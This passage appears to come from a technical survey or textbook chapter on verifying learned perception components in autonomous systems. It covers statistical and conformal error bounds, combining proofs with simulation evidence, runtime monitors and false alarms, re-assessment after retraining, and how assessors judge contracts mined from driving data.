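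These losses grow with the number of components. Twenty components at 99% each support a lower bound of only 80% for the whole system. A component with a proven contract adds no loss, because its contract holds with probability 1. For the braking car, engineers might prove the controller's contract, then record 1,000 approaches for the network and 1,000 stops for the brakes without a violation. The composed contract then holds with a probability of at least 98.6%, at 99.8% confidence. Up to one approach in about 70 could still fail, which is far too many for a car, and demonstrating a much lower rate takes so many tests that it becomes a problem for the safety case.

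### Taking the limit straight from the data

So far the engineers have known the limit in advance and counted violations. They can also derive the limit from data. Suppose they record the largest overestimate on each of 99 approaches, and the largest of these is 4.1 metres. They then write a contract with that limit.

The chance that the next approach breaks this contract follows from the single assumption that the 100 approaches, including the next one, are exchangeable. This means that every order is equally likely, as it is for independent approaches in the same mix of conditions. The worst of the 100 is then equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that it is the last is 1 in 100. In general, the next trace's error exceeds the largest error in n earlier traces with probability at most 1/(n + 1), whatever the shape of the error distribution and however the network works.

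This 1% is an average over all the sets of 99 approaches that the engineers might have recorded. If their set happened to be easy, the limit is too low and will fail more often than that, so a claim with a stated confidence has to allow for this. The limit will fail on more than a share q of future approaches only if none of the n recorded approaches was among the worst q. For independent approaches, the probability of this is (1 − q)ⁿ, the same formula as for clean runs, so 99 approaches support only a claim that the limit holds on at least 93.3% of approaches, at 99.9% confidence. The formula still applies even though the engineers chose the limit after seeing the data, because they chose only one number and set it to the largest error. It would not apply to a miner that also searched for the best light threshold.

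Conformal prediction is the general form of this method. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses it to bound perception errors. For a permitted failure rate α, engineers sort the n errors from smallest to largest and use the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the bound. With 99 approaches and α at 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest error. It excludes the four largest, which is useful if one approach produced a freak error of 20 metres. If the position is greater than n, there is no finite bound. A 95% contract therefore needs at least 19 approaches, a 99% contract 99, and a 99.9% contract 999.

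Changing the controller can easily break exchangeability. If the engineers use the 4.1-metre limit to lower the braking threshold, for example, the car gets closer to obstacles and its camera takes pictures unlike those in the data. Waite and colleagues therefore require every recorded trace to come from the controller they intend to verify.

The result is also an average over conditions. If 95% of approaches take place in full daylight and never break the limit, and the other 5% take place at dusk and break it 20% of the time, the contract still holds on 99% of approaches.

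### Limits that depend on the state

A single limit for all states can be too loose where accuracy matters. Suppose the braking car's network overestimates the distance to an obstacle by up to 8 metres when the obstacle is more than 70 metres away, but by no more than 3 metres when it is closer. A single limit would have to be 8 metres, which exceeds the permitted 4.7, so the engineers could not show that the car stops in time. With separate limits they could, because the larger errors occur only beyond 70 metres, where they do no harm.

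Waite and colleagues automate this. They divide the possible states into M regions and record the largest error in each region for each trace. They calculate a conformal limit for each region, with a permitted failure rate of α/M. By the union bound, all the limits hold together throughout a new trace with probability at least 1 − α. With more regions, the limits fit the errors more closely, but each region has a smaller permitted failure rate and therefore needs more data. A search algorithm chooses the region boundaries, giving more weight to states that the system visits often or early, because early uncertainty accumulates.

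Their test system is the mountain car, a standard simulated problem in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimates the car's position from an image, while the controller receives the true speed. The researchers blurred the images in all 4,000 simulated drives, although none of the training images were blurred. The blur did not invalidate the limits, because conformal prediction requires the calibration data, not the training data, to match the conditions of use.

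The researchers then calculated every position the car could reach over 90 steps if its errors stayed within the limits. With one limit for all states, the set of possible positions grew to a width of 0.939, about half the length of the track. Dividing the states into seven equal regions, each with its own limit, reduced the width to 0.203, and seven well-chosen regions reduced it to 0.115. An earlier method, whose limits vary with time instead of state, gave 0.225. The calculation with seven regions took about five times as long as the time-based one, because a set of positions that straddles a boundary has to be calculated separately under each region's limit.

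The advantage shrank somewhat in a follow-up by Geng, Waite and colleagues, who gave the time-based method more data for tuning. Its widest set fell to 0.177, against 0.115 for the seven regions. They also tested limits designed to hold on 95% of drives, and these held on 94.7% to 96.1% of 2,000 new drives. Figures just below 95% are compatible with the guarantee because it applies on average over calibration sets. Letting the algorithm give each region its own share of the 5% made little difference.

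### Controllers that use the limits

An error limit can also be used to plan a robot's motion. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that computes a path and a feedback controller together, using a perception error limit that varies with the state. The planned path can then detour through places where the camera is more accurate. If the limit is valid, the method guarantees that the robot respects its constraints.

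The researchers set the limit by fitting a smooth curve above the errors in a calibration set, allowing some errors to lie above it at a penalty. The paper mentions that conformal prediction could be used instead and would add a statistical guarantee. It also notes that the fitted curve is most reliable near the calibration data.

A simulated quadrotor and a simulated car, both steering from camera images, were each run 750 times, 50 times from each of 15 starting states. The quadrotor never violated a constraint, but the car did in 12 runs (1.6%). A valid limit and exact calculations would have prevented every violation, so some assumption or approximation must have failed. A comparison controller that planned as if perception were perfect violated the car's constraints in 6.5% of runs, so the fitted limit helped even though it gave no firm guarantee. By the formula for clean runs, the quadrotor's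 result supports a violation-free rate of at least about 99.1% at 99.9% confidence, averaged over the 15 starting states.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) applies conformal prediction to a network that chooses among a few discrete states. The network returns a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, rather than a single estimate. A shield, which filters the controller's actions, permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. For example, if the set covered obstacle distances from 40 to 60 metres, a shielded braking car would have to act as if the obstacle were 40 metres away.

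The test of the shield used a simulated wheeled robot standing in for a taxiing aircraft, with 15 possible combinations of position and heading. When the sets of possible states contained the true state 95% of the time, the robot completed more journeys than with an ordinary shield that used a single estimate. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets became so large that often no action was acceptable in every state, and the robot got stuck. It left the taxiway less often, but largely because it had stopped first. A fallback for when no action is acceptable, such as taking another picture or handing over to a person, would matter as much as the confidence level.

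A 95% guarantee per image is weak over a journey. If the misses were independent, a journey of 30 images would have no misses only 21% of the time, although many misses would do no harm. The shield also changes which actions the robot takes, and so which positions it reaches and which images it sees. The calibration images therefore no longer come from the same distribution as those in use. Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established the safety guarantee they want for each step. They suggest collecting new images with the shield on, recalibrating and repeating, but leave this to future work.

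### Combining tests, proofs and assumptions

*ScenicProver* applies these rules to a whole system. Engineers can test a contract in simulation, prove it in Lean, or assume it with a stated probability and confidence, for example because a manufacturer guarantees it. The tool then combines this evidence and prints the argument as a tree, with the source of every number.

The tool's main innovation is a rule it calls weak merge, which combines evidence from different conditions. Suppose a contract certainly holds in 35% of conditions and holds with probability p₂ in the rest. Overall it then holds with probability

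0.35 + 0.65 × p₂

Only the remaining 65% needs testing, so the whole simulation budget can go there.

In the first case study, a car must stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front. It measures the gap with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The manufacturers are supposed to guarantee that the radar is accurate to 0.1 metres if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser is equally accurate if there is no rain or snow. If both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate too, even if the camera is wrong. A Lean proof covers these conditions, which make up 35% of the total, and simulation covers the rest. A second proof shows that the controller brakes when the measured gap is too small. The brakes are assumed to be 99% reliable, at 99.9% confidence.

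In the second case study, a drone must fly along a wall in wind while staying at least 1 metre from the wall and the floor. It combines satellite positioning with a camera-based estimate of its own movement. Proofs and assumed sensor guarantees cover 53% of conditions. Claude Code wrote the drone's Lean proofs in a few minutes, so engineers need no longer test parts of a system just because proofs would take too much effort to write.

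The table shows the results after 8 hours of simulation. It leaves out runs that the tool rejected.

| Analysis | Runs counted | Runs simulated | Violations | Bound for the system | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, tests in all conditions | 3,594 | 3,594 | 220 | 91.55% | 99.8% |
| Braking, with sensor guarantees | 5,519 | 3,643 | 197 | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone, tests in all conditions | 1,752 | 1,752 | 0 | 99.61% | 99.9% |
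| Drone, with sensor guarantees | 3,718 | 1,738 | 0 | 99.81% | 99.9% |

The drone's figures follow from the formula for clean runs, which gives 99.61% for 1,752 runs. In the combined analysis, the tool simulated 1,738 runs and counted another 1,980 as successes because their starting conditions fell within the sensor guarantees. Since failures are possible in only 47% of conditions, the largest failure rate consistent with the tests falls by about half, from 0.39% to 0.19%. The combined analysis produced a better result in about 4 hours than whole-system testing did in 8.

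The braking comparison is harder to interpret. The paper describes 91.55% as the result of testing the whole system, but in its argument this figure is the 92.55% from testing the perception contract alone, minus 1 percentage point for the brakes. Directly testing whether the car keeps its distance might have given a higher figure, because the car can do so despite some perception errors.

Perception broke its contract in 6.1% of the runs that covered all conditions, but in only 3.6% of those counted in the combined analysis. If the simulated sensors had met their guarantees, the two rates should have been nearly the same. The difference is much too large to be chance, and may be because the sensors sometimes broke guarantees that the combined analysis assumed would always hold. It accounts for about 2.5 of the 3 percentage points by which the combined analysis did better.

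The stated confidence does not cover doubts about the sensor guarantees, because the tool treats them as certain. If the radar and the laser each met their guarantee on only 99% of drives, the system's bound could fall by up to 2 percentage points. Neither case study contains a trained network. The developers modelled every distance or position sensor, including the cameras, as the true value plus random errors. The bounds also apply only to the simulated system, and the developers leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. The studies therefore show that the method for combining evidence works, but they provide no evidence about any particular vision network.

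### When the error rates themselves are uncertain

Conformal limits and test counts treat each trace as a success or a failure. Another approach models each step with a table of measured error rates, like the Markov chains for TaxiNet on bright and dark taxiways. Such models treat each measured rate as exact. Scarbro and colleagues evaluated their shield in the same way, with rates from about 825 test images across 15 states, or roughly 55 per state.

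Using observed error rates as exact probabilities is risky for rare errors. If a network never makes a particular mistake in 100 images, that mistake has a probability of zero in the model, and a model checker will treat it as impossible. A 95% confidence interval for the same data runs from 0 to 3.6%. An interval Markov model uses such ranges instead of exact probabilities. Peper and colleagues build one in four steps.

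1. Divide the system's states into small tiles, and collect the network's estimates in each tile.
2. For each tile, calculate a confidence interval for how often each estimate occurs.
3. For each tile and estimate, use the known controller and equations of motion to find every tile the system could move to next.
4. Use a model checker to find the lowest probability of success that is possible with any rates inside the intervals and any of the possible moves.

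The algorithm as printed calculates intervals only for estimates that occurred at least once in a tile, so engineers who want to cover unseen errors would have to extend it.

The guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − α, the system succeeds with probability at least 1 − β. Here 1 − α is the confidence in the intervals, and 1 − β is the lowest probability of success the model checker finds within them. Wider intervals raise the confidence but lower the guaranteed success rate, because they include worse rates.

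The check for a new environment has the same structure. It uses Bayesian statistics to calculate a range of plausible error rates, first treating all combinations of rates as equally likely and then updating with counts from the new data. The share of plausible rates that lie within the old intervals becomes the new confidence, 1 − γ. The guaranteed success rate stays the same, but the confidence in it falls. If the network's errors in fog are completely different from those in the original data, the confidence drops to zero and the old guarantee gives no assurance there.

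The confidences of 0.65 to 0.78 in their unchanged navigation task are medians over all the tiles, so up to half the tiles had lower confidence. The researchers chose the median because a few tiles with little data would otherwise dominate the result. But the original guarantee requires the rates in every tile to lie within their intervals, and the researchers' theorem for new environments applies to their most conservative measure, the lowest confidence in any tile. The medians are therefore better for detecting a changed environment than for stating the confidence in a safety claim.

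The guaranteed success rates were very conservative. In the same tests, the guaranteed rate was only 58%, although the system succeeded in all 4,000 runs in the unchanged environment. In a separate experiment, halving the width of the tiles raised the guaranteed rate from 3.6% to 99.98%. For a version of the mountain car, the method guaranteed success with a probability of 99.9%, but only from starting points such as one near the top of the hill, with the car already at full speed and about four steps from the goal.

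A model with exact rates is often more useful for comparing designs or conditions, such as bright and dark taxiways, because it gives a best estimate instead of a worst case. Intervals are better for claims that others will rely on, because they show how much the result depends on limited data.

Neither kind of model can represent errors that come in runs, such as those a low sun causes. A conformal bound on the worst error in each trace allows for them, because an approach counts as one bad approach whether it has one bad reading or ten.

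## Monitoring contracts in operation and revising them

A network that meets its contract on 99% of test approaches can do much worse in conditions that the tests did not cover. Engineers therefore use runtime monitors, programs that check during operation whether a stated property holds. The braking car's most important property is that the network never overestimates the distance by more than 4.7 metres at 20 metres per second. A monitor cannot check this directly because it would need the true distance, which the car relies on the network to estimate.

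### What a monitor can check without ground truth

The contract's assumption is the easiest part to check. The car can use a light sensor and a rain sensor to check whether it is driving in daylight and dry weather. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors like these, which check the operational design domain (ODD), from those that look for inputs unlike the training data and those that look for signs of error inside the network.

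They built one monitor of each type for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and angles with permitted ranges. The input monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are), and rejects the image if any value is extreme compared with the training images. The third monitor compares values from the network's last layer with those recorded for correct detections.

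Each monitor misses different problems. The operational design domain (ODD) required clear daylight, but the data set did not record the weather, so the ODD monitor could not detect fog. Only 64% of the original training images were inside the ODD, so a monitor based on all of them could have accepted conditions the system was not intended for. A network can also be right or wrong about an image whether or not the image is familiar.

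A second sensor gives more direct evidence. Suppose the braking car has a radar that is accurate to 0.5 metres. If the network's estimate is more than 5.2 metres above the radar reading, the network must have exceeded its limit of 4.7 metres. If the difference is no more than 4.2 metres, it must have stayed within the limit. These conclusions depend on the radar meeting its own contract, and heavy snow might affect both sensors. Many vision tasks have no such alternative. Radar, for example, can measure the distance to an obstacle but is much less useful for deciding whether it is a pedestrian.

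A monitor can detect some violations of certain guarantees from the estimates alone. The network's original contract required every estimate to be within 2 metres of the true distance. At 20 metres per second the car gets 2 metres closer between readings, so an estimate can be at most 2 metres above the previous one and at most 6 metres below it. A rise from 52 metres to 58 proves that at least one of the two estimates broke the contract. This check misses a network whose estimates are always 10 metres too high. A monitor cannot check the looser limit of 4.7 metres on overestimates this way, because that limit allows the earlier estimate to be far too low.

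The car can also calculate some true distances after it has stopped. If a parking sensor measures 3 metres to the obstacle and the car has travelled 45 metres since an earlier reading, the true distance at that reading was 48 metres. The calculation comes too late to help on that approach, but it gives engineers labelled data from ordinary driving.

A safety proof usually depends on several assumptions. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) uses monitors to estimate the probability that each assumption holds, then combines the estimates. If a proof requires a dry road and a clean lens, and the monitors estimate their probabilities at 95% and 90%, the probability that both hold is 85.5%, provided the two are independent. In tests on a mountain car and an underwater vehicle, the combined estimate predicted safety better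 than any single monitor.

A contract's assumptions must not be much stricter than safety requires. If engineers have proved a system safe only for a noiseless sensor, a monitor that checks this assumption would raise alarms almost constantly on a real system, even when the system was in no danger.

### Responses and false alarms

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that engineers specify a threshold, a response and a deadline for every condition they monitor, as well as who has the authority to resolve the event. For the braking car, part of the specification might look like this.

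| Condition | Alarm | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean lens | Blurred patch in the same place for 10 s | Warn the driver and clean the lens | End of the drive, if the patch is small |
| Daylight | Less than 2,000 lux | Slow to 14 m/s | Before an obstacle comes within 50 m |
| Agreement with radar | Network more than 4.2 m above radar | Let a simpler controller brake using the radar | Before the true distance falls below 43.3 m |

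Slowing to 14 metres per second is a mild but effective response, because it raises the overestimate the car can tolerate from 4.7 metres to 25.3 metres. The last response in the table has to be almost immediate, because waiting for two more readings to confirm an alarm uses up 4 metres, more than the 2.7 metres the car would otherwise have had to spare. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, notes that monitors that predict failures give earlier warnings, but only if their predictions are accurate and fast enough.

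In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested an emergency braking fallback in the driving simulator CARLA. A neural network drove the car through a town, while a conventional program tracked objects ahead with a laser scanner and braked if a collision seemed imminent. The program prevented between 54% and 76% of the crashes that the network would have caused, depending on the traffic and how much the network had been trained.

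The program also raised false alarms at 0.4% to 1% of the time steps when no intervention was necessary. The simulation had ten steps a second, so it averaged one false-alarm step every 10 to 25 seconds. A car that braked hard each time would be unusable, and it might be dangerous because the driver behind may not stop in time. The researchers did not measure this danger, since they enabled the emergency brakes only in the last two seconds before a crash. When Ruchkin and colleagues score monitors, they treat false alarms as safe and missed alarms as unsafe. In traffic, that is reasonable for a warning or a gradual reduction in speed but not for emergency braking.

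Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if dangerous errors are rare. Suppose the network makes a dangerous overestimate on one approach in 1,000. A monitor detects 95% of these but also raises an alarm on 1% of the other approaches. In 100,000 approaches, the monitor will raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. For this reason, Dario and colleagues measure how much a monitor reduces the system's availability, as well as how much danger it removes and how much remains.

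In *Runtime Monitor Synthesis for Automotive Software Architectures*, Okumus, Zacchi and colleagues (2026) automatically generated monitors from the contracts of the services that make up a car's software. They tested the monitors in the CARLA driving simulator on a system that assists drivers in construction zones. There is much less research on how to respond to the problems monitors detect. In the mapping study by Okumus and colleagues, 38 of the 288 papers proposed ways to monitor a system in operation, but only five discussed how to limit the consequences of unexpected behaviour.

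### Monitoring each component on simulated drives

Monitoring every component's contract can help engineers find where a failure began. *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems* (Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, 2024) applies this method to InterFuser, an existing learned driving system, on 288 simulated highway drives. The simulator recorded every car's true position, so the researchers could also check the perception contract, which a car on a real road could not do.

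The contract for the whole system guarantees that the car never hits a vehicle in front. The perception component must identify which lane other cars are in and estimate their positions with an error of at most 2 metres. The control component must brake whenever the estimated gap, minus 2 metres for this error, is no more than 1 metre longer than the stopping distance. Contracts for the environment state how braking changes the car's position and exclude some behaviour by other drivers. A model checker proved within seconds that the smaller contracts together refine the larger ones.

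The researchers then alternated between this proof and the simulated drives. If a contract is too weak, the proof fails. For example, the model checker once found that a car could be just outside the danger zone, and so not obliged to brake, but one step later be too close to stop. The researchers added a guarantee about the environment to exclude this case. If a contract is too strong, an acceptable drive violates it, and the engineers loosen the contract or adjust a constant such as a safety margin. The new environment guarantee failed on 146 drives, mostly because another car cut in too closely, but the researchers kept it because they had meant to exclude such manoeuvres.

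The same choice arises for the braking car. If a low sun makes the car overestimate a distance by 5.2 metres, loosening the guarantee to allow an overestimate that large would stop the alarms. It would also invalidate the safety argument, unless the engineers raised the braking threshold from 50 metres to at least 50.5 metres.

The car crashed on 62 of the 288 drives. To find the components at fault, the researchers looked at the unbroken period of danger immediately before each crash. They also split the control component in two, because its contract failed so often. The planner works out how far ahead the road is clear, and the decision component uses that distance to decide whether to brake.

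| Contract | Drives with a violation (of 288) | Crashes preceded by a violation (of 62) |
|---|---|---|
| The car brakes whenever it is in danger | 151 | 57 |
| Perception | 169 | 58 |
| Control | 127 | 52 |
| Planner (part of control) | 123 | 50 |
| Decision (part of control) | 105 | 45 |

The planner typically failed when another car was only partly in the lane. InterFuser had detected the car but misjudged its sideways position or angle, and so predicted a clear path. The decision component sometimes failed to brake even though the planner's distance indicated danger. In 51 crashes, both perception and control had broken their contracts, so repairing only one might not have been enough. In three crashes, the driving system had met all its contracts. These were counted because the researchers' definition of a crash mistakenly included cases where another car hit InterFuser's car first and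 dragged it forward.

These results show which components were failing before a crash, but not that the failures caused it. In 61 of the 62 crashes, the car was too close to the car ahead to be sure of stopping throughout the final period of danger. In many of these, another car had probably already cut in too closely. However, the stopping-distance test treats the car ahead as stationary, so braking might have prevented more than one of the crashes.

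The contracts also require nothing of InterFuser when the nearest car is more than 20 metres ahead, because InterFuser detects nothing beyond that distance. With the braking assumed in the study, a car can stop within 20 metres only from speeds up to 13.6 metres per second (49 kilometres per hour). This part of the specification is therefore based on the network's detection range, which is too short for highway speeds.

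At least 107 drives violated the perception contract without a crash. Some of these violations are useful warnings of faults that could cause a crash on another drive, but a car that warned its driver about every one would do so on more than half its drives. The planner and decision contracts are more promising for real roads because they mostly compare estimates, predictions and commands that the car already has.

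### Correcting estimates during the drive

A monitor can also change an estimate before the controller acts on it. Miao and colleagues invert a perception contract, much as Sun and colleagues did for the quadcopter, to find the true states that could have produced the current estimate. The controller then acts as if the car were in the riskiest of those states.

Suppose that in fog the braking car's network overestimates distances by up to 8 metres, well above the permitted 4.7. An estimate of 57 metres then means the true distance is at least 49. The correction gives the controller 49 metres instead of 57, and the car brakes in time. With the correction, the network only has to meet the looser limit of 8 metres, which would otherwise be unsafe. However, when an estimate of 57 metres is accurate, the car brakes sooner than necessary.

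Miao and colleagues learned the inverse from about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates. They used a Bayesian neural network, whose weights vary randomly each time it runs, so repeated runs on one estimate produce a set of possible states. They tested the method in CARLA on a car that must stay in its lane and keep a safe distance from the car in front. The 54 scenarios combined three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers.

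With perfect estimates, the car was safe in all 54 drives. With the real perception networks, it was safe only in the nine drives with clear weather. In the remaining 45, which all had some fog or rain, it left its lane or hit the other car. The correction made 33 of these 45 drives safe and kept all nine clear-weather drives safe. The 33 drives took an average of 2.8% longer than with perfect estimates, so the car was not safe merely because it stopped or drove very slowly.

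The researchers found that in all 12 remaining failures, true states fell outside the learned sets. Their safety proof does not cover such cases. On test data, the learned sets included the true state only 91.2% of the time. These misses explain why the guarantee failed, but probably not why these particular drives failed, because the results differ greatly between controllers.

| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Made safe by correction |
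|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit (modified) | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley (modified) | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 |

The learned sets had an average miss rate of almost 9%, so they probably also missed the true state at times during the successful drives. The kinematic controller apparently tolerated these misses, while the Pure Pursuit controller often did not. Improving the learned sets would help, and choosing a controller that tolerates misses better might also help.

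The method also needs a ranking of states by risk, in which any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. Distance provides such a ranking for braking, because braking that avoids a near obstacle also avoids a far one. States are harder to rank for steering, because if the car could be near either edge of the lane, steering away from one edge moves it towards the other.

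### One contract for each situation

Records from operation can also improve the contract. *CUBICS* gives a component a separate contract for each situation, such as rain at night, and counts the component's successes and failures in each. After r successes and s failures, the expected success rate is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), and the uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). With no data, the expected rate is 50% and the uncertainty is 1.

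The car's situation may be uncertain. If the estimated probability is 80% for clear weather and 20% for fog, *CUBICS* counts a failure as 0.8 of a failure in clear weather and 0.2 in fog. In a simulation of 5,000 operating cycles, the estimated failure rates for eight situations approached the true rates. However, the program was always given the true situation, so the simulation did not test this way of dividing failures between situations.

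Sharing evidence in this way makes situations look more alike than they are. Suppose a detector misses 50% of pedestrians in fog and 10% in clear weather, and the two conditions are equally common. The car's weather estimate always has 80% confidence and is correct 80% of the time. The shared counts then approach miss rates of 37% for fog and 23% for clear weather. More data will not correct these rates, because the update doesn't count a miss as evidence of fog. The error is dangerous because it understates the miss rate in fog, where the detector is worst.

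The main evaluation used the object-detection network YOLOv12 on 10,000 road images from the public BDD100K data set. Each person in the images counted as one trial.

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
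| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The pooled rate is close to the rate on a clear day but much higher than the 25% in fog at dawn or dusk. That 25% comes from only 22 people, some of whom may have been in the same picture, so it is mainly useful for deciding where to collect more data or restrict the car's use. *CUBICS* combined all the situations into one figure and got the same 65.3% as pooling, but with about 21 times the uncertainty. Separate rates are more useful when the mix of conditions changes. For a car that drives half its time on clear days and half on rainy nights, they give about 62%, which can't be calculated from the pooled rate alone.

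Estimates for rare situations are also sensitive to labelling errors. *CUBICS* reports that such errors mainly blur the differences between situations and do not lead to overconfidence, but its formulas suggest that they can cause overconfidence when a situation is rare. If someone mislabelled 1% of the clear-day evidence as fog at dawn or dusk, those 42 cases would outnumber the 22 real ones. The expected rate would rise from 25% to 51%, and the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030.

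Describing situations in more detail requires much more data, since ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations. *CUBICS* also treats every miss as equally serious, whether the person is directly ahead or far away behind a parked car. It does not yet combine contracts across components, so it cannot show how a 25% detection rate in fog would affect the whole car. It never discounts old evidence, which becomes a problem when the network changes.

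### When the network changes

Retraining a network invalidates only some of the evidence for its contract. For the braking car, the effects would be as follows.

| Evidence | After the network is retrained |
|---|---|
| Limit of 4.7 m derived from the brakes and controller | Still valid |
| Tests of the brakes and proofs about the controller | Still valid |
| Composition of the contracts | Still valid if the new network's contract refines the old one |
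| Mined error limits, conformance tests and counts for each situation | Expired |
| Detection and false-alarm rates of the monitors | Expired, even if the monitors are unchanged |

The last row is easy to overlook. Terrosi and colleagues tested the same braking monitor with five versions of the driving network, saved at different stages of training. These are the results for two of them in normal traffic.

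| Measure | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevents | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |

The extra training made the network much safer on its own, but the car with its monitor became slightly less safe. The network had learned to avoid many of the hazards that the monitor could handle, so the monitor could handle a smaller share of those that remained. Across all traffic conditions, the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. An engineer who assumed that the monitor still worked as well as before would have predicted 0.107. The simulated car crashed far more often than any real product would, so these rates do not apply to real cars. The results do prove that the effect can happen, so engineers have to test the new network and the monitor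 together.

Repeating every assessment after each update takes a lot of work. *Transfer Assurance* observes that current practice would require a full new assessment and a new safety case (the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe), and argues that the effort should be proportionate to the change. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) proposes tagging the parts of a safety case and expressing each piece of evidence as a formula or a measurable quantity. Engineers could then look up what a change affects and recalculate it. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) aims to avoid some retesting. Its method finds a range of weights within which the network provably meets a given specification, so developers can retrain freely inside that range. The method helps only if the range is wide enough to allow useful updates.

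An updated model can also run in shadow mode, processing real sensor data without controlling the car. For the braking car, engineers could compare the model's estimates with the distances reconstructed after each stop. If they found no violations in 688 independent approaches, they could claim with 99.9% confidence that the model meets its contract on at least 99% of such approaches.

In shadow mode, the old model still determines the car's path, so the test does not show what happens when the car acts on the new model's estimates, including how the new model performs after its own mistakes. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends first testing an update on fixed sets of normal and difficult cases, then running it in shadow mode or in a limited release before giving it full control. If problems appear, operators can stop further learning, return to an earlier model, restrict the conditions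 of use or ask a person to review the system.

Guissouma, Zink and Sax (2023) combined shadow mode with contracts. As Okumus and colleagues describe it, their method checks updated models against safety contracts written in advance, and lane keeping is one application. If a model violates a contract, the system automatically returns to the previous validated model. Of the 288 studies in the mapping study, only this one covered learned components, monitoring and a response to failure together.

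Returning to the previous model is a good remedy for a bad update because the evidence collected for that model applies again. It may not help if the violation came from a change in the world, such as a new type of road barrier, because the old model may handle the change just as badly. It also cannot undo a late braking command, so the car still needs a fallback that can act during the same approach to an obstacle.

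## Judging whether mined contracts establish safety

An assessor decides whether a company's evidence justifies putting a car on the road. Suppose the makers of the braking car submit a contract mined from the network's recorded drives, along with test results, a derived error limit and a proof about the controller. The assessor has to judge how strongly, if at all, each of these supports the claim that the car is safe.

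### When the contract describes a fault

Suppose the mined contract guarantees an overestimate of at most 6 metres, because that was the largest error in the recordings, and the network then stays within 6 metres on 1,000 new approaches. This is good evidence that the contract describes the network correctly but no evidence of safety, because at 20 metres per second the car can tolerate only 4.7 metres. A worse network would have a looser mined contract, so almost any network can pass this kind of test.

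The remedy is to compare the mined contract with an independent requirement. The safety argument then depends on two claims: that the network conforms to the mined contract on new data, and that the mined contract refines the requirement. A mined bound of 2.2 metres in daylight is strict enough for daytime driving, but it does not refine a requirement that also covers night driving, because the contract assumes daylight and the requirement does not.

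The assessor can check that a requirement is independent by asking whether its numbers would change if engineers retrained the network. The 4.7-metre limit comes from the brakes, the braking threshold and the time between readings, so it would stay the same. The 20-metre range in the InterFuser contracts would change, because it was the distance at which that system could detect other cars.

In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) checked networks against requirements that people had written. Their data set contains 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each. Every road user or traffic light has a box around it with some of 41 labels, such as "pedestrian", "brake" or "junction". The researchers wrote 243 rules about which labels can occur together, for example that a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time.

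Six models were trained on the labelled videos without being given the rules. Each model gives every label a score between 0 and 1 and reports the labels that score above a threshold. Even at the threshold with the fewest violations, more than 90% of the predictions broke at least one rule, and the figure reached 99% at a threshold of 0.9. The models were among the best of their time, but they are too old to indicate how often current models break such rules.

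Not every violation was a dangerous confusion. Two rules require each box to have at least one road user or traffic light, and each road user to have a location. A model that outputs no labels breaks both, which probably explains some of the violations at high thresholds. Still, if a miner had kept only the rules a model always satisfied, the resulting contract would have left out every rule the model broke.

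Detection accuracy and compliance with the rules were poor guides to each other. One model had a better detection score than another but broke the rules more often. Using the rules both in training and to correct the output stopped the best model from breaking any, but raised its detection score only from 30.8 to 31.8 out of 100. If a model labels a red light both red and green, removing "red" satisfies the rule but leaves the wrong label. The 243 rules exclude most of the 2.2 trillion possible label combinations but still permit about 5 million, and usually only one is right for a given box.

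An assessor should also ask how the rules were chosen. Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only rules that every human label in the data satisfied, so they dropped the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, which some incorrect labels violated. That was reasonable for a research data set. In a safety argument, the developers should correct the labels and keep the rule, or the requirement will gradually come to describe the data, including its errors.

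### Failures too rare to test for

For random hardware failures at its highest safety level, ISO 26262 gives a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one in 100 million hours. The target does not apply to software, but it indicates the scale of the problem. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%, so

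t = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3.0 / 10⁻⁸ ≈ 300 million hours

This is the formula for failure-free test runs, adapted to continuous time. Driving day and night, one car would need about 34,000 years, and 10,000 cars would need 3.4 years. A single failure during the test would raise the total driving time required to about 474 million hours.

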